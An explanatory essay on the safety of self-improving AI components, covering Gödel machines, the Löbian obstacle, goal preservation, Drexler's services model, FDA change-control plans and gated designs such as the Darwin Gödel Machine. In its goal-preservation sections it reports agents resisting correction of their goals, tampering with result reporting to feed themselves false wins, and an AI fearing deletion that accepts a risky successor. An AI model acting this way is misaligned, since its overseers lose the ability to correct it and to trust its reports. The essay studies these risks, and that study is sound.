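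3. The axioms also define the utility, typically the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$, given its own state $s$ and the state of the environment:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, \text{Env}\right]$$

4. While the first part of $p$ carries on with its work, the proof searcher runs through short programs that generate proofs. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so an invalid step cannot get in.
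5. Each attempt pairs a proof with a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, that would rewrite $p$. The searcher is looking for a proof that running *switchprog* now leads to higher utility than leaving $p$ as it is:

$$\mathcal{A} \vdash u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep } p)$$

6. When it finds one, the machine runs *switchprog*. This can replace any part of $p$, including the proof searcher.

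The comparison in step 5 is demanding because the value of keeping $p$ includes the chance that the machine will keep searching and find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore already accounts for the alternatives. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine can't get stuck with a change that is better than similar changes but worse than a very different one.

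This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the machine's resources and the way the initial searcher looks for proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over some real improvements. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs are too long for it to find. In some specially constructed environments, it could never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. Human engineers regularly improve programs by relying on tests rather than proofs, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the recent success of AI followed a shift from logic to statistical learning. It is hard to imagine axioms that would let anyone prove that a large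 neural network will earn more reward after a round of training.

For a safety argument, the dependence on the axioms matters more than the missed improvements. Suppose the courier planner were a Gödel machine that used its old score as its utility, and its axioms described only dry months. It could validly prove that dropping the weather correction raises utility, but some shifts in snow would still exceed the ten-hour limit.

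The proof searcher is inside the machine, which can rewrite it, so a Gödel machine counts as a free component. It's a free component with a very cautious rule for changing itself. (An outside gate could settle for evidence weaker than proof.)

### The Löbian obstacle

Requiring proof also creates a problem in logic, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next. They studied agents that act only on proofs. For such an agent, trusting later agents means being able to prove that their conclusions will be true, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains.

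An agent $A_0$ proves statements in a theory $T$, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The notation $\Box\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. $A_0$ takes an action $b$ only if it has proved $b \to G$, meaning that $b$ leads to its goal $G$. $A_0$ is considering whether to build a faster successor $A_1$ that follows the same rule in the same theory.

By reading $A_1$'s code, $A_0$ can prove that $A_1$ will do $b$ only if $T$ proves $b \to G$. To conclude that $A_1$'s action will really lead to $G$, it needs one more step:

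$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$$

In words, if $T$ proves that the action leads to the goal, then it does. $A_0$ needs this for every action that $A_1$ might take, and it cannot list them in advance, because the successor is useful only if it finds proofs that $A_0$ has not found. The step seems harmless, since anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes what $T$ proves. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

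$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \quad \text{then } T \vdash \varphi$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it can prove anyway. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself only where it "already knows the answer". If $A_0$ had the missing step for every possible action, $T$ would prove that every action, including driving the vans into the river, leads to the goal.

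Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Logicians can construct a sentence $\psi$ which amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$", so that $T$ proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$$

Now suppose that $T$ proves $\psi$. Then it also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. Whatever $T$ proves, it can also prove that it proves, so it proves $\Box\psi$ as well, and putting the two together it proves $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this whole piece of reasoning, which gives

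$$\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$$

Together with the assumption, this yields $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves $\Box\psi$, and therefore $\varphi$.

The proof requires very little of $T$, and the same problem arises outside formal mathematics. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same conditions and become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. An agent that changes its own code faces the same obstacle even if it builds no separate successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such a machine cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change.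 A Gödel machine would face this problem whenever the value of a rewrite depended on the proofs the new version would later accept.

The obstacle is not evidence that a successor will be unsafe. $A_1$ may be perfectly reliable, and an agent that refuses to build it loses only the improvement. But the agent can hardly improve itself at all unless it accepts less than proof, and then it no longer has the guarantee that the proofs were supposed to provide.

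### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around this problem is to give each successor a weaker theory. In a sequence of theories that starts with $T_0$, each $T_{k+1}$ consists of $T_k$ plus every statement of the form "if $T_k$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". An agent that reasons in $T_3$ can trust a successor that reasons in $T_2$, because $T_3$ includes these statements about $T_2$. That successor can trust one that uses $T_1$, and so on. A planner that begins with $T_{365}$ and rewrites itself every night reaches $T_0$ after a year and has no weaker theory in the sequence to give its next successor. The designers could start much higher, and route planning may never need the stronger theories, but the number of generations is still limited, and each version can prove less than the one that built it.

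Another approach keeps the theory unchanged and restricts what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the successor only think, while the first agent acts. The first agent then has to accept the successor's conclusions only one at a time, and need not vouch for everything it might ever conclude. For a self-changing machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, which would remove some of the freedom that caused the problem.

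*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead proposes two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a reasonable account of human-like knowledge and belief. A consistent logic can describe a self-reflective agent without contradiction, but someone would still have to prove within that logic that the agent would build only safe successors.

Many researchers have turned to agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that is very confident in its successor, but not certain, might avoid the obstacle the theorem poses. In the same year Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues proposed a framework, sometimes called probabilistic reflection, in which an agent can reason about its own probabilities without contradiction. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports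 that Armstrong removed an obstacle without showing that any such agent does trust its successor, and that no computer could run the framework. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a procedure that revises numerical estimates in response to arguments, any of which a later argument may overturn. It seems plausible that such a procedure could trust itself, but this remains a conjecture.

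Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, addresses the problem that no real reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Under a classical test, an agent's beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on. The test assumes that the bookmaker can work out everything that follows from the agent's beliefs. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with a simple strategy and limited computation can find such bets. Beliefs that meet this standard have many good properties, including some that concern reasoning about themselves. But early on they can be almost anything, because the reasoner has done little computation, so an agent that used them to decide which later versions of itself to trust would be making an almost arbitrary choice. At any moment, the reasoner also has probabilities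 for only finitely many statements, and a full description of its own beliefs is much larger than any of those statements.

Demski and colleagues proved some positive results, which they call mathematical sketches. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act before it learned its situation. In one form of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does and not on how its code works. The three-line proof relies on the fact that for any policy that includes self-changes, there is another that behaves the same way without them.

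Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single decision settles everything and no version has to trust another. They want results that respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent generally cannot predict what a more capable successor will do and has to trust it on more abstract grounds. The other form of the theory chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but allows a new kind of failure. For example, someone might ask such an agent to press a red or a green button, wipe its memory of the choice, and then ask again. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other self will probably choose red, it does better to choose red too, although both selves would do better with green. The agent would then have a reason to rewrite its decision procedure.

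Demski and colleagues had to assume that such cases do not occur. They also assumed that each self-change alters the agent's response to just one observation and cannot set off further self-changes, and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

A component that rewrites its own code changes its response to countless observations at once, so the theorem is far from covering it. Demski and colleagues expect they can loosen the limit on self-changes considerably, but not remove it altogether for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

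### Would an agent refuse to improve itself?

Löb's theorem blocks an agent that demands proof. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would hold back on ordinary prudential grounds. Salib, a law professor, starts from the standard case that advanced AI endangers people. A system can combine great ability with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it will find it useful to survive and to gain resources and power. And nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable system has the right goals. Salib's observation is that all three premises also apply to an AI that is thinking of building a better one. (He speaks of an AI's fears and reasons, but notes that readers can take these words as metaphors for how it would act.)

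Salib's example is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system starts to take apart the hardware on which its creator runs. Copying the first AI's goal into the second would not necessarily prevent conflict. If the goal counts only paper clips that the AI makes itself, the copy counts only those the second AI makes, and the two compete for the same steel. The first AI could avoid this by having both systems maximise a single stored number, or by retraining itself instead of building a successor. Salib argues that even then it faces the same difficulties as human designers. Training produces subgoals that nobody chose, such as stealing a vacuum cleaner in order to clean a room, and nobody can yet identify them by inspecting a trained network.

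Omohundro and Salib both assume that an agent judges a self-change by its present goals. Omohundro expects the agent to improve itself and keep its goals, whereas Salib expects it not to change itself because it can't be sure of keeping them. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues doesn't face this uncertainty, because it knows what every change will do.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. If it recognises the danger before it can align the improved version, it has reason to wait. He thinks this order is by far the most likely, since people of ordinary intelligence can already see the risk but have not solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems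 reach roughly human ability, at least if the systems themselves can decide. Competition might push each of them to improve anyway, but he cites work in game theory suggesting that AI systems could cooperate on restraint more easily than people can.

Critics have replied that many improvements carry little risk of changing an agent's goals. An AI could run on faster processors, add memory, or acquire a better model of the world without having to solve alignment again. It could also find a more efficient algorithm and prove that the results stay the same, which is the kind of rewrite a Gödel machine searches for. After several safe steps, it might be capable enough to check riskier ones. A defender of Salib's argument can answer that people usually fear other changes, and that changes that transform a system's abilities are also more likely to alter its goals. That answer is reasonable, but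 a defender who gives it concedes that an AI might improve a great deal through safe steps alone.

A second reply is that the barrier is higher for some goals than for others. An AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips may be able to confirm fairly easily that its successor has the same goal. An AI with something like human values, which are complicated and hard to write down, would have to be much more careful. If so, caution would hold back well-meaning systems but not dangerous ones. It is uncertain, though, how much a simple goal helps. A short formula is easy to copy, but if the hard part is making a trained network pursue it, a simple goal may be almost as hard to pass on as a complicated one.

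Some critics also suggested that an AI could proceed in small steps, test each one, and restore a backup if its values began to shift. This works only while the version in charge still has the old values, because a version with new goals would judge by those and have no reason to restore the backup. An AI in danger might also accept a risky improvement. If it expects people to delete it, a successor that roughly shares its current goals would serve them better than no successor.

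Salib's argument covers only systems that consider whether to improve themselves. The courier planner rewrites itself every night because a programmer set it up that way, and it doesn't model a successor that might turn against it. People could also pressure more capable systems into rewriting themselves.

### Preserving the wrong goal

A successor that an AI can trust isn't necessarily one that people can trust. The critics made this point against Salib, and it applies to every result about goal preservation. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function $u_1$, on the assumption that $u_1$ captures what people want. In the ideal case, goal preservation guarantees that the agent's utility function never changes:

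$$u_t = u_1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

To conclude that the agent satisfies the specification $S$, the designers must also show that whatever maximises $u_1$ satisfies $S$. No theorem about self-change can prove this, because the claim is about the agent's initial goal.

Suppose the original courier planner is a perfect realistic agent with its old score as its utility function. Even if it kept that score through ten thousand rewrites of itself, it would still drop the weather correction at the first opportunity. Adding a penalty for long shifts would help, but the score would still not be equivalent to the specification, which forbids every shift over ten hours. An agent that maximises an expected total will accept an occasional illegal shift if the extra parcels outweigh the penalty.

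An agent that protects its goal will do so even if the goal is bad. Everitt and colleagues name resistance to modification as the main risk of their realistic agent. If the designers get $u_1$ wrong and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because a corrected version would do worse by $u_1$. If a realistic agent is designed to learn the right goal from people by changing $u_1$, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It may also remove any built-in tendency to try unfamiliar actions, because experimenting usually gives worse results in the short term, and it can then get stuck with false beliefs about the world.

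An agent that preserves its goal can still falsify its evidence. In the chess example, a realistic agent would refuse to reset its utility function, because doing so would make it play worse chess. But it might tamper with the program that reports each game's result, which would leave the utility function unchanged and feed it false wins. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Similarly, a planner that receives its driving times from the drivers' phones could keep its goal and interfere with the clocks.

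## The view that the component should not improve itself, or only within limits fixed in advance

The courier company's trouble with snow began when the planner rewrote itself. If the planner had stayed as its engineers built it, the tests they ran before launch would still apply to the program in use. Some people conclude that designers should rule out self-change, or allow only changes that somebody has examined before the system goes into service. They can hold this view without believing that self-change always ends in harm, because they think it destroys the guarantee and that designers can do without it.

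### An agent built from known algorithms

Yudkowsky applies the idea to very advanced AI. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which developers use algorithms that people already understand to build the first AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation, and the AI does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage comes from something else, such as a very large computing cluster. In the entry's example, an AI solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology by running something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's machines, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict protein structures without rewriting itself, so at least that part of the example did not need a self-improving system.

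According to Arbital, such a design would make several problems much simpler. One is goal preservation, since an agent that never rebuilds itself has no successor to pass its goals to. Another is ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal stated in human terms to the concepts the AI uses to represent the world. If those concepts keep changing, the connection can break. Limits on dangerous capabilities also become easier to maintain, because the agent does not rewrite the code that sets those limits. None of this corrects a mistake in the original design, so a planner that ignored the weather from the start would go on ignoring it.

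Restricting self-improvement means giving up whatever capability it would have added, and nobody knows how much that is. If self-change brings large gains early, developers who avoid it will lose to those who don't. Arbital gives this as one reason MIRI did not limit its research to designs with this restriction. A reply below the entry suggests that such a design matters most if a well-funded organisation could do without these gains and still not fall behind a smaller rival.

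It is also unclear what counts as self-improvement. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce error, could be described as a network improving itself. The same reply does not count it, because people still understand the algorithm afterwards. So the reply accepts some change, and the important condition is human understanding. Another commenter asked about an agent that keeps finding better features, the properties of the data on which it bases its predictions, and trains itself on them. Such an agent might become very capable without editing its code, and the definition does not make clear whether that counts.

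Yudkowsky adds that developers cannot keep a design fixed just by intending to, which weakens the proposal considerably. People can't alter how their brains do arithmetic, but they built calculators because they don't always think the way they would like to. An AI with a large gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think might do something similar. Its developers might have to supervise it constantly to notice, and could still miss some cases.

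For example, suppose the courier planner cannot edit its own code but can save files. It could save a table of travel times and look them up instead of running its own slower calculation. At the extreme, an agent could write a new program, start it and leave the work to it. A ban on self-change must therefore cover what the agent can write, run and rely on outside itself. Arbital concludes that the design may need further work on corrigibility (an agent's acceptance of correction by people) and on keeping the gap between the agent's actual and preferred ways of thinking small. But those are among the problems the fixed design was supposed to make easier.

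The caveat is about agents that have preferences about their own thinking, and a route planner has none. But a planner that searches blindly for a higher score could find the same trick if its possible moves include writing files.

### Services that improve AI without an agent that improves itself

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers would give up very little by not letting a component improve itself. He accepts that Good's intelligence explosion is possible, but denies that it requires a machine that transforms itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Specialised systems can take over these tasks one by one, and each system can help build better versions of the others.

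In Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", AI technology as a whole improves recursively, although no individual system has to improve itself. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, and one such service is developing new services. Someone could use these services to build a self-transforming agent, but that agent would be a product of AI development and would have no natural role in carrying it out.

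Drexler's argument depends on a distinction between learning and competence. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, the expert could still solve difficult problems. The two abilities normally go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. They use a learning algorithm to produce a system that may not contain one itself, and each released version can be fixed. Drexler grants that "self-modification" may be a natural term when new code automatically replaces the old. But he thinks it usually works better for developers to collect data from many copies of a system, build an improved version centrally, test it and then distribute it.

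The courier company could work this way. If forty depots ran the same planner and sent their records to one development team, the team would have snow data from the northern depots before it snowed in the south. A planner that learned on its own at a southern depot would have records only from dry weather. Each release would also give someone an occasion to check the planner's contract. But the team could still release a planner without the weather correction if its tests measured only planned time per parcel.

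The problem is harder when services form a loop, in which system A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. No system improves itself, but the group does, and if each new version goes into use without anyone outside accepting it, the group as a whole can change itself freely. Drexler proposes separating basic research from applications. Research services could produce better algorithms and training methods quickly and with little human guidance, while the applications that act in the world would stay outside the loop and be carefully managed. This works only if research systems affect the world solely through the results they hand over, and if people can judge those results, since a flaw in a better training algorithm could spread to every application built with it.

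Drexler offers his model both as a description of how AI already develops and as a recommendation. He thinks developers would have little incentive to build risky self-transforming agents, because services could do everything such agents were supposed to be good for. He also says services bring many risks of their own. They could make dangerous agents easier to build, and researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

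*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) calls Drexler's ideas important but questions many of his conclusions. The main objection to his model is that integrated agents may be more useful. Someone running a business may want to give one system an open-ended instruction, such as to earn money, and supervise it very little. With separate services, somebody has to pass results from one to the next and keep track of the overall plan. An agent that learns on the job can also take account of a road closure the same morning, whereas a fixed planner may need a new release first.

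Drexler replies that drawing a boundary around a system does not simplify its contents. An integrated agent would need the same abilities, and its developers would also have to make it tightly integrated and autonomous. This reply was more convincing in 2019. A single language model can now translate, write code and plan, and Drexler has since acknowledged that such models undercut his argument about complexity. His point about separating learning from use has held up better, since developers commonly train a model, fix its weights and then release it. But being able to separate the two won't stop companies from combining them if customers will pay more for an agent that keeps learning.

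### Changes that somebody accepts in advance

Makers of medical software already face a version of this choice. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market by then were typically locked. Manufacturers could still update them, but generally had to make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement helps ensure that the evidence the FDA reviewed still applies to the product being sold. It also delays the improvements a program could make by learning from each hospital's scans.

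In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a middle course. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can authorise a device together with a plan for changing it later. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which retains the three parts that the edition of December 2024 set out:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans, with the characteristics and performance that the changed device should have.
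2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. It covers the management of data, retraining, the evaluation of performance and the update procedure, and it fixes in advance the criteria that a change must meet.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with the risks.

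FDA slides summarise the first part as what the manufacturer intends the algorithm to become as it learns, and the second as how the algorithm will get there.

The 2024 edition covers both changes that people make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, which FDA calls "continuous learning", so in principle a self-improving component could operate under a plan. If a change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the change needs no new submission.

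The manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before introducing a significant change that the plan does not describe, or a planned change if its retraining fails or the result misses the performance criteria. If the manufacturer departs from its plan and sells the device anyway, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Minor changes that would never have needed a submission don't belong in a plan, and the manufacturer only has to document them. The guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is.

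Two of the rules are relevant to the problems of self-improving components. The first is that the manufacturer cannot change the plan itself without a new authorisation. In Pu and colleagues' notation, a device may revise its policy $h$, and perhaps parts of its learning bias $B$ if the plan includes them, but not the procedure $U$ that governs later revisions.

The second rule makes drift harder. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new one with the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The courier company had no such protection because it compared each estimate only with the previous version's.

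The FDA also expects manufacturers to test on data not used in training, generally from different sites, that represent the patients and settings for which the device will be used. A similar rule would require the courier company to test its planner on data from snowy days, if the company counted snow among the conditions in which the planner would be used.

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for systems it classes as high-risk, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Under Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, a system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.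 An unplanned change is substantial only if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

In the United States the FDA reviews each plan, but in the EU many providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a company may be the only one to judge whether its list of changes is acceptable. The European rule gives less protection in those cases, because there is no reviewer to point out a danger the provider has overlooked.

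Fixing limits in advance can in principle save the safety argument. Let $M$ be the set of all versions of the planner that the limits allow, and let $P_m$ be the planner in version $m$. The engineers need to show that

$$\text{for every } m \in M, \quad P_m \models C_P$$

If engineers can show in advance that every permitted version meets the planner's contract, no permitted change can break it, which refutes the lost-guarantee reading for that component. This is realistic when $M$ is small. A planner that may adjust three numbers, each with ten settings, has 1,000 versions, and engineers could test them all. The FDA asks for less, because it accepts the list and the procedure in advance and the manufacturer tests each new version when it arrives.

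### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. The third of the three aircraft had a flight control system, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains. A gain determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error. In thin air the surfaces have to move a long way to have any effect, but in dense air at high speed the same movement can make an aircraft unstable. The MH-96 raised the gain until a small, steady oscillation showed that the controls were close to instability, and lowered it when the oscillation grew, rather than looking up the right gain for each altitude and speed.

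On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 266,000 feet. According to NASA's account of the accident, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls during the climb. Near the top of the flight, the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams apparently misread an instrument and turned it further in the wrong direction, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin in a steep dive at 118,000 feet, high enough that he still had a good chance of recovering. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate, which kept it from reducing the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The nose pitched up and down more and more violently until the aircraft broke up at around 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

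The self-adjusting system was therefore only partly responsible for the accident. The investigators traced the original loss of control to the wrong heading, which they attributed to a misread display, distraction and possibly vertigo, and they thought the electrical fault had added to the pilot's workload. The MH-96 prevented a recovery that NASA considered likely, but it did not cause the spin. Nobody can know whether a system with preset gains would have saved the aircraft.

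The accident is not evidence about components that rewrite their own code, because the MH-96 only adjusted its gains, which is the narrowest kind of self-change. It could move a few numbers within a range that its designers had chosen, and its program stayed the same. The adjustments lasted only as long as the flight conditions that prompted them, so they hardly count as self-changes.

It does show that limiting the range of a change may not be enough. Each gain suited some conditions and was dangerous in others, so safety depended on the rule that chose between them. That rule used the oscillation to measure stability, and the measure failed after the spin. Engineers who fix limits in advance therefore have to examine the adjustment rule as well as the permitted settings, including in conditions they don't expect the system to meet.

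### Fixed weights with a changing memory

Language-model agents are a difficult case for this view because the model's weights often stay fixed after release while the agent adds notes to its memory and writes new tools. Suppose the courier company uses such an agent as its planner. After a month of dry weather, the agent notes that plans score better without the weather correction, and it writes a script that leaves the correction out of its travel times. The weights have not changed, but in snow the agent again estimates 9.6 hours for a shift that takes 11.6.

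It isn't clear whether this agent fits Yudkowsky's definition. People know the algorithm that runs the model, and nothing has modified it, but the script plays the same part as the calculator in his caveat. Drexler's category of fixed releases doesn't resolve the question either, because it covers the model but not the agent as a whole. The FDA's definition of "locked" is easier to apply, and the agent doesn't meet it because it changes with use.

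The other half of that definition fits language models badly. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in two different ways even when nothing in it has changed. Engineers can still measure how often such a model makes a dangerous mistake, and the figure remains valid until the model or its instructions change, including through use.

A fixed program can in fact behave like any other program if somebody controls its data. Let $F$ be a program that reads its memory $m$ and an input $x$. If $F$ can run whatever code it finds in its memory, then for every program $p$ there is some memory $m_p$ such that

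$$F(m_p, x) = p(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Fixing $F$ then rules out no behaviour except what limits on time and storage exclude. An agent that can write and run scripts is close to this situation. To constrain such an agent, the limits on self-improvement have to apply to the whole agent, including its memory and tools.

The company could freeze the agent's memory and tools between releases. The agent would be as predictable as an ordinary fixed program, but it could not remember a gate code that a driver reported yesterday. Or the company could instead allow only certain kinds of notes, such as gate codes and opening hours. This limit is hard to enforce by reading the notes, because a language model can treat almost any text as guidance. For example, a note that Mill Lane is quick in all weathers looks like harmless local knowledge but could still lower an estimate.

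Testing every permitted memory in advance is impractical. Fifty possible notes, each either present or absent, give $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. Checking them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than 35,000 years. It is better to restrict what the notes can affect. If a separate program that the agent cannot edit calculates the length of each shift from its own data, no note or script can lower the estimate for a given route. The agent could still learn a better order for the stops. This restriction protects only the contracts that somebody has written down, and it makes the agent less useful wherever its own estimates would have been better.

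The FDA has begun to consider the same difficulty in medical devices that use generative AI, and issued a discussion paper on them in August (FDA, 2026). *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that these devices could evolve through changes to the underlying model, prompts, retrieval methods, guardrails or the logic that coordinates their steps. The agency thinks this can make it harder to confine a device to its intended use. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

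National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed "competency assessment", modelled on the training of physicians, and notes that monitoring may have to include the foundation model on which a manufacturer builds its device. The proposal is only a basis for discussion and changes no rules. If the FDA moved in this direction, it would rely less on listing changes in advance. Examiners who license a physician do not list everything the physician may later learn. They also accept that some mistakes will come to light only in practice, which the courier company's specification does not allow.

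## The view that changes can be made safe by an outside gate

Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer lists its planned changes, then tests each new version before release. Many engineers would keep the tests but drop the list, letting a component rewrite itself in any way it can find as long as something outside it decides which rewrites take effect. On this view, the component doesn't need good goals and nobody has to foresee what it will try, because a bad rewrite does no harm until it goes into use.

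### The parts of a gated design

A full design has five parts, which work in this order:

1. The component proposes a change. It writes the new version as a separate copy while the old version carries on. If the courier planner edited itself in place, a faulty rewrite would already be planning shifts before anyone had tested it.
2. An evaluator tests the copy on whatever the rest of the system relies on, as well as on the component's own score. For the courier company, this means comparing the copy's estimates with the times drivers really took, including on snowy days. An evaluator that looked only at planned time per parcel would favour the planner that ignores snow.
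3. A gate accepts or rejects the copy. The component must not be able to alter the gate, its pass mark or its test records. A planner that could delete the snowy days from the records would pass without being any good in snow.
4. The accepted version runs with limited permissions, because tests miss things. The planner may read the map and propose shifts, but it can't message drivers or edit the shift checker. Without such limits, one wrong acceptance endangers everything the planner can reach.
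5. If the new version turns out badly, the company rolls back to the previous one. It needs a stored copy, a record of what changed, and some sign of trouble that doesn't come from the planner. Without rollback, bad changes stay in place, which is one of the conditions for risk to accumulate.

Writing $G(P') = 1$ when the gate accepts version $P'$, the safety argument now needs

$$\text{for every } P', \quad G(P') = 1 \Rightarrow P' \models C_P$$

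A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change. With a sound gate, only the accepted versions have to meet the planner's contract, so the planner can propose changes much more freely than when engineers fix limits in advance and every version within those limits has to meet the contract. Several theorems discussed later concern whether a sound gate can still let useful changes through. Most gates in use today rely on tests and can at best make a wrong acceptance unlikely, so the design also needs its last two parts.

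### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with test results. Its system is a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. The underlying language model stays frozen, so the changes affect the agent's tools, instructions and workflow. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

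Each round of the SWE-bench run (SWE-bench is a set of real software problems from open-source Python projects) goes as follows:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and existing children lower it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
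3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it no longer works or can no longer edit code, the program discards it.
4. Otherwise the agent attempts 50 more tasks, and the strongest candidates another 140. It joins the archive whatever its score.

After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent. Its lineage had added finer file editing, repeated attempts at a task, and a step in which a model chooses the best attempt. On Polyglot, a benchmark with exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The authors ran all of these tests themselves.

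Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without its archive, so that each agent built on the latest working version. It did worse because one poor change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a gate that rejected every decline would have ended that lineage. The archive avoids this by letting a weak agent remain as a starting point for others without doing real work. The courier company could likewise keep hundreds of experimental planners and let only one plan shifts.

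The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, and nobody used them for real work. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour. The agents could not change the program that kept the archive and chose parents, so they were not free in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues leave making that program modifiable to future work. That change would remove much of what makes the design gated.

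Selection by tests can overstate an agent's ability. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The first agent had scored about 14 percent on both. Picking the best of many agents on a small test partly rewards luck, and the agents had also studied their logs from those tasks. But much of the gain was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent, about twice the first agent's score, on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

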